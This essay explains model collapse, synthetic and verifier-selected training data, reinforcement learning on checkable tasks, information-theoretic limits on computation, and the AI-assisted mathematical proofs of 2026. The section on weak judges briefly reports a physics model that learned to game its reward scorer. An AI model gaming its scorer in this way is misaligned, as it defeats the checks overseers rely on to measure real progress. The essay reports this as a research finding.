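A developer that keeps all its own human data may still train on text from other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such arrangements as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on it. A source is stable if it never changes. In the paper's theorem, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no link back to any stable source. The paper defines collapse as error that grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

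Suppose three models train only on one another's output, so their errors grow without limit. A fourth model, trained on 90% real data and 10% output from one of the three, also collapses. It inherits about 10% of that model's error, so its squared error includes about 1% of that model's squared error and also grows without limit. This is the *p*²*c*² term of strong model collapse, except that *c*² now increases with every generation.

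That could take a very long time, and it requires the fourth model to keep using the bad source in every round. It also requires a group of models with no stable data, which is unlikely while major developers keep their archives. A model that trains only on synthetic text from a frozen model does not collapse in this sense, because the frozen model counts as a stable source, but it does inherit the frozen model's mistakes.

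### What counts as real data?

The theorems use "real data" for different things:

| Result | What serves as real data | Must it be new in each round? |
|---|---|---|
| *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | One original batch that follows the true rule, kept permanently | No |
| Barzilai and Shamir | One original sample from the true distribution, kept permanently | No |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Anything from the distribution on which the model is tested | There is only one round |
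| Jangjoo and colleagues | At least one outside point in every round | Not to prevent collapse, but reuse ties the model to the chosen point |
| Khelifa and colleagues | A fixed share of samples from the true distribution | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Output from a source that never changes | Yes, but a frozen model can supply it |

None of these theorems requires the data to be human. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, answers from British patients could count as synthetic for a model that doctors will use in Japan.

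The accumulation theorems assume that the true distribution never changes, so they require only a stored sample, even when the target is human writing or preferences. But human language and preferences change, so an archive that ends in 2026 can keep a model faithful only to what people wrote up to then.

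## Can selected synthetic data make a model better than its source?

Keeping the original data can stop a model from getting worse, but developers who pay for synthetic data want the next model to be better than the one that generated it. Copying the source model gives no reason to expect improvement, because a perfect copy of a model that is right 30% of the time is also right 30% of the time. Selecting the good answers can make the next model better, because whatever separates them from the bad ones adds information that the source model lacked.

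### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones keeps 285 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so the selected set is 89% right. If the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers, 350 of them get through and the set is only 45% right. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after selection = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

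The odds that an answer is right start at 3 to 7. The first verifier multiplies them by 19 and the second by 1.9. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate multiplies them by 1, so it doesn't raise the share of right answers, however strict it is. A verifier that accepts only 10% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones would leave a set that is about 90% right, but the developer would have to generate nearly ten times as many answers to end up with the same number. This calculation doesn't account for which questions the right answers belong to. If all 300 are answers to easy questions, the selected set will contain no right answers to hard ones.

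*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for questions with two possible answers and with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the selected set becomes perfect if most of the set is right, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if most of it is wrong. With the stricter verifier above, the next model would still succeed if the source were wrong up to 95% of the time. With the lenient one, the limit is about 66%, so a source that is wrong 70% of the time is slightly too inaccurate.

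In their experiments, they trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its top answer was within 1% of the correct value on 20% of problems. The model could often produce a good answer, but its own probabilities didn't reliably identify it. When it generated 50 candidates per problem, at least one was within 1% on 60% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close on only 19%.

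New models trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, despite having 50 times as many examples. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models matched the original when the verifier let through a little over half of the wrong answers. By the arithmetic above, only about a third of the answers left in that set were right. Training data can therefore be mostly wrong and still help, presumably because wrong answers to such problems vary widely while right ones agree.

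### Rewriting human text

A model can produce useful synthetic data with hardly any checking by rewriting existing web pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to find out when this helps. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages from Common Crawl, and the researchers mixed the results with untouched pages in various proportions.

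Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Text rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model was no more useful than text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter one, and sometimes less useful. This suggests that the benefit comes mostly from tidying the text and varying its form, rather than from knowledge the rewriter adds.

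All of the source documents in this method are human-written, except for any machine-generated text on the web. Results got worse when Kang and colleagues removed most of that material and had the model write textbook chapters from scratch, using only keywords and outlines drawn from web pages. Models trained on these textbooks alone had notably higher loss than models trained on web text, and in small training runs the best share of textbooks in the training data was often below 5%.

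The researchers project that nearly every mixture containing synthetic text would eventually beat web text alone. This can be consistent with the strong-collapse theorem, in which even a small synthetic share holds a model back, because the theorem compares synthetic data with perfect samples of the data the model will be tested on, and unfiltered web pages are not perfect samples. The study also covers only one round of training. All the models it trained were smaller than the rewriter, so it shows that rewriting can improve on the source text but leaves open whether the new model can surpass the model that did the rewriting.

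### Sampling and filtering solutions

A more direct use of selection is to have a model attempt problems with known answers, then train on only the solutions that reach the right answer. STaR, an early example, did this with reasoning problems. The model writes the solutions, but people still supply the problems and the answer key.

The human contribution to selected synthetic data is easy to miss when it comes through the verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2, a Meta language model, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers kept the eighth of its summaries that most resembled the human ones. A model trained on those summaries beat even a model trained on every human summary. But the verifier had used all the human summaries to make the selection,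 eight times as many as the original model was trained on.

The model also improved when it kept only the summaries it was most confident about, with no outside judge. Feng and colleagues explain that most of the articles were new to the model, so selection favoured articles it could learn from easily. In this case, the new information came from the journalists who wrote the articles.

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately used synthetic data without filtering it. They fine-tuned models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures in which 0 to 50% of the examples came from the model itself. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.1% with no synthetic data to 22.8% with 20%, 19.3% with 30% and 14.2% with 50%. Reading comprehension fell much less, probably because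 the passage constrains the model's answer. With 30% synthetic data, the smallest model lost 38% of its accuracy in mathematics and the largest lost 16%.

Du and colleagues conclude that up to 20% synthetic data is safe. The decline is plausible, but the exact thresholds deserve little weight. Mixtures with more synthetic data also had a smaller share of human data, so some of the loss may come from having less human data. The paper also gives two different figures for accuracy in mathematics after one round with 30% synthetic data, 19.3% in one place and 23.8% in another. Its claim that a model becomes overconfident before it becomes less accurate relies on the 23.8% figure.

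The builders of the K2-Horizon models described earlier used far more than 20% synthetic data. But they had other companies' models add reasoning that people rarely write down, whereas Du and colleagues had each model imitate itself. The safe share of synthetic data evidently depends on which model generated it and what it adds.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning builds selection into training. In a common version for checkable tasks, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, none of them differs from the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity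 in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, so it learns least from the hardest problems.

More attempts per problem can help. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a solution, and 512 have a 40% chance. *BroRL* (2025) took a model whose progress had levelled off after long training and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, which brought further gains in programming and logic puzzles.

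People wrote the problems, answer keys and tests used in this method, as well as the text the model learned from beforehand, though they don't grade the answers. Developers can make more problems by combining existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains two problems so that the answer to the first is needed to solve the second. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

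Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues described in 2025, trains a model without a human problem set. The model invents short exercises in the programming language Python and solves them. It may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model also earns a reward for inventing exercises that it solves only some of the time, which keeps the difficulty near the limit of its ability. The researchers reported that it did better overall at programming and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

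The "zero" refers only to those problems. Alibaba had trained the starting models on a huge body of human text and code. People also designed Python, the three kinds of exercise and the rule for rewarding them. So Absolute Zero is evidence against the fresh-input claim within programming, where a computer can check every exercise, but not against the archive claim.

### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

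A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

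In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from about 96% to 50%. The trained model is far better for someone who makes one attempt at each problem, but worse for someone who can make 256 attempts and recognise a correct answer.

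Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

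A model that guesses often enough will eventually hit the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. In one set of 25 problems that the model seldom solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

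ProRL, an Nvidia project, challenged this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reporting that the set of problems it could solve had grown. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included Nvidia researchers, then tested the released models in *The Invisible Leash*, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a few kinds of puzzle, however, the first version of ProRL kept its lead over its base model no matter how many attempts the researchers allowed.

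Sometimes one model solves a problem that another misses only because of luck or a limit on the length of each attempt. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models and counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved by the same standard, the gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved and found that just five reflected real differences in physics. The starting models solved most of the others when given more attempts. Much of the apparent gain under tight limits came from models learning to finish before reaching the limit.

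Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built tiny models with full control over their training. The models first learned arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 steps, which they had almost never solved. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a much larger model to write precise specifications for programs, reports a similar gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 33 problems after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed to solve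 one that it had.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two camps tested different things. Standard mathematics is common on the web, so pretraining has already covered it and reinforcement learning can add little. Reinforcement learning can add more on less familiar tasks, provided the model occasionally succeeds at them. This explanation fits most of the evidence. It also implies that a base model's pass@256 need not be a permanent limit, because each round of training can make harder problems solvable enough for the next round to learn from.

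The process seems to need some examples to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five steps only if they had first seen examples with two, even though they already knew each step separately. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models could transfer their skills to a new kind of setting when that setting made up 1% of their pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1%. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that required a new strategy. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems per round, all at or just beyond the models' limit, and followed this with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by half a point. The starting examples could be very few and could come from another model.

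For novelty, the losses matter as much as the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds them concentrated among problems the base model rarely solved, because a small group of attempts often contains no rare solution to reward. Training can therefore cut off the tails of the model's output distribution even with a perfect verifier. Nearly all of these studies used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are poor evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

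### When the judge is weak

Mathematics and programming suit these methods because checking an answer takes little time or money and rarely misses an error. A proof checker, for example, accepts almost no wrong proofs. In medicine, a biopsy can settle many diagnoses, but it costs more and takes longer.

Other subjects have only partial verifiers. A program can check the dates and quotations in an essay on why the Roman Republic fell, but nobody can rerun the first century BC without Caesar to test its explanation. A government that changes its housing policy may wait ten years for the results, and by then interest rates and migration will also have changed. Even if the results were clear, people would still disagree about whether cheaper homes were worth the lost countryside. For questions of taste, there is little to measure except an audience's reaction, and the audience's taste can change.

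Developers often use another language model as the judge in such cases. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), for example, uses three language models to evaluate the research ideas its system proposes. Their agreement is evidence that models rate an idea highly, but weaker evidence that the experiment would work or that scientists would care about the result.

Shared biases can make a judge much worse than it looks. Suppose that half of the errors made by the earlier model, which gets 700 of 1,000 questions wrong, are misconceptions that the judge shares. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers, 95% of the shared errors and 5% of the other errors. In total it accepts half of the wrong answers, so the selected set is 45% right, as in the second example above. But 95% of the errors in that set are shared misconceptions, and the next model will learn them as facts.

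Asking the same judge again would raise the share of the set that is correct to only 46%, even if its random mistakes differed the second time. A second, equally lenient judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would raise it to 61%. The independent-errors claim therefore matters for training, because a person who is no more accurate than the model could still improve its data by being wrong about different things. Later sections cover whether people and models differ in this way and how far models share one another's errors.

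A model can be better at a task than another model and still be poor at selecting that model's best outputs. In the news experiment, Feng and colleagues also had a fine-tuned Llama 3 model choose among Llama 2's summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its choices were about as useful as random ones.

Training can also make a judge less reliable. The 5% error rate in the first example applies to answers the model gives before it has trained against that verifier. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so wrong answers that the verifier accepts also become more common. In one of Yang's experiments, a physics model earned extra reward for setting problems up well, and it learned to game the scorer so thoroughly that Yang could not measure whether the reward had helped. A developer can catch this by regularly comparing the judge's verdicts with answers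 known to be right or wrong. Calculations or experiments can supply those answers for a physics problem, but people have to supply most of them for an essay or a housing policy.

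## Can computation alone create new knowledge?

A proof checker only runs a program, without new observations or human input. Yet models trained on answers selected by such programs became better than the models that wrote the answers, as if running the program had added information. Two standard theories of information seem to rule out the possibility that computation alone can add information.

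### The argument that it cannot

Claude Shannon's theory, published in 1948, treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* explains, learning that an event with probability *p* has happened provides −log *p* of information. In base 2, the unit is the bit, so the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit and a one-in-1,024 event provides ten. The mutual information *I(X; Y)* is the average number of bits that learning *Y* removes from the uncertainty about *X*.

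Suppose *X* affects *Y* and *Y* affects *Z*, and *X* has no other influence on *Z*. The data processing inequality then states that

*I(X; Z)* ≤ *I(X; Y)*

so nobody can learn more about *X* from *Z* than from *Y*. For example, let *X* be whether a patient has a disease that half of such patients have, *Y* the result of a blood test that is right 89% of the time, and *Z* anything a computer works out from that result. Before the test, the doctor's uncertainty is one bit, and the test removes about half of it. A program that reads only the test result cannot remove the other half, however long it runs, but a second blood sample might. Random numbers don't help either, because the inequality also covers processing that involves chance. If *X* is the world, *Y* is human writing and *Z* is synthetic text generated from that writing alone, then the synthetic text contains no more information about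 the world than the writing did.

Kolmogorov complexity leads to a similar conclusion. The complexity *K(x)* of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f(x)*, then

*K(f(x))* ≤ *K(x)* + *K(f)* + *c*

where *c* is a fixed constant, because anyone can describe the output by giving the input and the program. A program a few hundred characters long can print a trillion digits of π, so by this measure the trillion digits contain hardly any more information than the program.

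### What finding a factor adds

Computation can teach people something even when the answer follows from what they already know. For example, 8051 equals 83 × 97. No other pair of primes has that product, so someone who knows the number has no uncertainty, in Shannon's sense, about its factors. A short program can compute the factors from the number, so adding them to a description of the number barely changes its Kolmogorov complexity. But most people who see 8051 can't say whether it is prime. They can find its factors by trying the primes in order, which succeeds at the 23rd attempt, or more quickly by noticing that 8051 is 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

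The gain matters more with larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method could recover them from their product in a human lifetime. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difference. By Shannon's measure, a spy who intercepts the product has all the information needed to work out the secret key, but still can't read the messages.

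The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called the philosophical version of this problem the "scandal of deduction". In 1953 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published a theory in which a statement's information consists of the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid deduction is true whenever the premises are, so it rules out nothing that the premises had left open. By that measure, nobody learns anything from a mathematical proof. Hintikka distinguished depth information, which deduction cannot increase, from surface information, which it can. A reasoner who saw every consequence of the premises immediately would gain nothing from a proof, but real reasoners have limited time and memory, so they do gain.

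### Information for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build that limit into the definition of information. They take some data *X* and a time limit *T*, and consider every program *P* that can, within the limit, both generate data like *X* and calculate how probable any given data is. Among these programs they choose the one, *P\**, that gives the shortest total description:

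|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P(X)*]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data once one has the program. For the chosen program, the researchers define

*S_T(X)* = |*P\**| and *H_T(X)* = E[log₂ 1/*P\*(X)*]

*S_T* is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing power can learn from the data. *H_T* is the time-bounded entropy, whatever still looks random to that observer.

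A set of hospital records might be a million bits long. A very short program that treated every bit as a coin toss would still need all million bits to specify the records. A 20,000-bit program that captured how symptoms relate to diagnoses might need only 600,000 more, for a total of 620,000. If no other program within the time limit gives a shorter total, the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000.

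A pseudorandom generator shows why the definition needs both parts. It is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string, and if it is secure, no reasonably fast test can tell that string from coin tosses. Suppose a secure generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. An observer who knows the generator but not the seed could in principle calculate the probability of a given output by trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, but this would take far longer than the time limit allows. Within that limit, the observer can do no better than treat each bit as a coin toss, which takes only a tiny program. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is therefore close to its maximum, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The computation has produced almost a million bits of apparent randomness, but nothing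 that anyone could learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Other programs of about the same size do produce structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update together at each step. A rule determines each cell's next state from only its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule assigns a next state to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

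Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules on 100 million tokens of data each:

| Rule | What happens to the row | How the model learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The pattern moves sideways | Almost perfect very quickly | Low | Low |
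| 30 | The result looks like noise | No progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Shapes form, travel and collide | Slow, steady improvement | High | Medium |

Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight outcomes and take the same amount of computing to run. The amount of computing a calculation takes is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to learn from its results.

The structure also depends on the observer. A further experiment with rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could write out the steps in between. With little computing power, the direct model did better, apparently because it had learned shortcuts such as which shapes travel and what happens when they meet. Past a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because this model could now learn the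 simple rule and apply it 48 times. Knowing about the shapes and their collisions is useful only to an observer that lacks the computing power to do that. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect that a stronger observer will find more structure, not less, in most natural data.

### What the measure does not show

Data can have high epiplexity without being useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position followed by the moves. The second format is harder because the model has to work out the moves from the position, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the second format were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. The researchers stress that a model may learn a lot of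 structure that is irrelevant to the task someone cares about.

The measure also does not depend on whether the data is true. A novelist could invent an alien anatomy, with diseases and thousands of consistent patient records. A model might find as much structure in those records as in real ones, but that structure would not help a doctor.

The researchers prove that computation can create apparent randomness, but their proof that data with high epiplexity exists guarantees only a small amount of epiplexity, which grows with the logarithm of the data's size. The claim that simple programs can produce a lot of learnable structure depends on experiments like the one with rule 54. There, the researchers estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's loss falls during training, and their simpler method typically gives figures several times higher than their more rigorous one. The two methods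 mostly rank datasets in the same order, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the estimated amounts.

In one of those comparisons, web text had higher epiplexity than the same number of tokens of chess games, which in turn had higher epiplexity than small images. Over 99% of the information in the images looked random. This ranking fits the observation that models trained on text learn skills they can use elsewhere, but it doesn't show that only people could have produced such data.

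### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest example of useful knowledge that came from computation. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, but no human games to learn from. A neural network estimates which moves look promising and which player is likely to win. A search program uses those estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, then trains the network to imitate the search's choices and predict the results of the games. Each round of training improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

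The rules and the algorithm fit into a short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information. But Finzi and colleagues point out that it stores megabytes of learned numbers, which amount to superhuman judgement about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. For someone who wants to win a game today, the network is much more useful than the short program, which needs thousands of hours of computing to produce it.

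The original AlphaGo learned from human games and went on to beat the best players. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play and became stronger still. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* takes this as evidence that human data was not the main limitation. The evidence is good for Go. People still contributed the game and the goal of winning, but the system needed no further human input to discover how to play well.

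In these games, every fact about a position follows from the rules, so AlphaZero did not need to gather evidence from the world. Few subjects outside games are like this, and mathematics is the most important of them.

### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate machine checks found no errors and that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In Hintikka's terms, the proof added no depth information to those axioms, even though mathematicians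 had been looking for it for more than 160 years.

The proof's logic needs only axioms and definitions, but Alpöge and Claude relied on much more to find it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so another company's AI supplied one of the starting points. The Lean proof also uses published results, which Rubinstein has listed, and Claude had learned mathematics from existing human work. The proof is therefore strong evidence that computation can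 extract very important knowledge from existing mathematics, but not that a system could have found the proof without that mathematics or without Alpöge.

Other proofs from the same weeks bear on whether AI only recombines what people have written. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, considers the proof's central construction entirely new. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. A construction that surprises a leading specialist is new in the sense that matters most to mathematicians, even if every ingredient has some precedent in the literature,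 as is the case for most human discoveries.

People have helped check OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang–Mills theories describe three of the four fundamental forces. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that physicists had used them successfully for decades with approximations and simulations, but nobody had shown that the exact theory satisfied a consistent set of axioms. Mathematical physicists had done this for simpler theories and made some progress on harder ones. Few people worked on the problem because it seemed too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on. Solving it required more effort rather than new facts about the world, and AI made that effort much easier to provide.

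OpenAI sent its proof to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who assembled a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. It was harder to tell whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced. Its formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. A proof checker could not have detected the gap, because it checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, not whether that statement matches what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory". People made that comparison in this case, though a capable AI might well learn to make it from published physics.

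The committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The objection is about fairness, but it also shows that the machine completed a construction that other people had begun. A reader who saw only the headline might think it had created the theory's foundations from nothing.

A computer can also certify a theorem before anyone understands why it is true. Rubinstein's draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps without a readable proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts must turn into understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) denies that OpenAI's October release of over 700 files advanced mathematics at all,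 and calls for a science centred on human understanding. The dispute is partly about who counts as the knower. An AI system can build on a theorem as soon as a computer has checked it, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true may have to wait for a better proof.

### Learning more than the author knew

Human records can also contain knowledge that the people who made them never had. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who spent years recording the positions of the planets. An AI that had read everything written up to 1601 except Brahe's work could be trained to predict each position of Mars he wrote down, and training would reinforce whatever made its predictions more accurate. From Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards, so a model that worked out how the planets move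 would predict those turns better than one that had only learned Brahe's habits. Brahe didn't know the laws of planetary motion, but an AI could still learn them from his journal. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's observations to discover that planets move in ellipses.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. A model trained on Brahe's journal of planetary observations can learn only as much about Mars as the journal contains. But the journal contains more than Brahe understood, and the inequality allows a model to learn the rest.

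Finzi and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment. They generated sequences of eight symbols from tables that gave the probability of one symbol following another, and trained a model on the sequences together with part of each table. The program that generated each sequence had the whole table and didn't need to infer anything, but the model had to learn to use the visible part while estimating the hidden part from the sequence. Its final loss matched what the best combination of these two strategies would achieve. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the culprit at the start but the reader has to identify the culprit from the clues.

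A model trained on Brahe's journal might not discover the laws. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well with circles upon circles, and a network could likewise find a pattern that fits the data without finding the cause. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* acknowledges that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The argument shows that imitating people need not limit a model to what they understood, but training may still not find the deeper explanation.

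The accuracy of the record also matters. Kepler gave up on circular orbits for Mars because his best circular model missed some of Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Ancient observations were often off by more than that, so an astronomer with only those observations could have blamed the discrepancy on measurement error. More calculation could not have replaced Brahe's better instruments.

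### What has to come from the world

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows what computation can and can't supply. They applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 random cells, hid some of the starting cells, and had a model predict the result. With five cells hidden, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows. The model behaved as if it tried all of them and eliminated those that conflicted with the part of the result it had seen so far. The computing needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. But even with enough computing, the loss never fell below one bit per hidden cell, because each hidden cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and nothing else in the data could reveal which.

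Facts like the state of those cells are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise. Finzi and colleagues suggest that if a big enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. But a simulation of physics still needs a starting state, and the laws of physics don't determine which patients in Manchester have a rare disease today. Even if a simulator could generate every possible state of the city, someone would have to observe the real city to know which simulation matched it.

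In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later used similar reasoning about Mercury to predict a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier used much the same methods both times, and he could not have learned which planet was real by doing more arithmetic.

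An AI system could have settled both questions with a telescope and no human help. A missing fact has to come from people only when it is about what people feel, believe or would choose.

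## Is a fixed archive of past human work enough?

An archive contains nothing about what happens after it closes. A collection of everything people had written by the end of 2018, for example, would contain nothing about Covid-19. Archives also miss earlier things that nobody wrote down. Instruments, experiments or records of what people do can fill some of these gaps, but filling the rest requires living people.

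### What an archive leaves out

Of the gaps in a fixed archive, later events are often the easiest to fill without new human writing. Laboratories can read the genes of a new virus, and satellites can photograph a flood. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* argues that AI weather forecasts would improve with more live sensor readings. New temperature readings would help such a system more than another essay about the weather. Elections are different because machines can count votes only after people have made their choices.

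Words and tastes also change only because people change them, though nobody has to write anything specifically for an AI system. A supermarket's sales records would show that shoppers were buying less oat milk, and recordings of ordinary speech would show a word taking on a new meaning. Both are fresh human input. Sales records are weaker evidence of why shoppers changed their habits. Oat milk may have become too expensive, or people may have tired of the taste, and the quickest way to find out is to ask them.

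Much skill is never written down. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how. Reed, who doubts that AI can become superintelligent inside a data centre, told Transformer that even if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he suspects it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and that the first attempt to use it would fail. An AI system might not need the nurse to acquire the nurse's skill, since it could follow thousands of patients through cameras and heart monitors and learn for itself which signs come before a crisis. Learning from the nurse would then be a shortcut, but a valuable one if the alternative is to watch thousands of people deteriorate.

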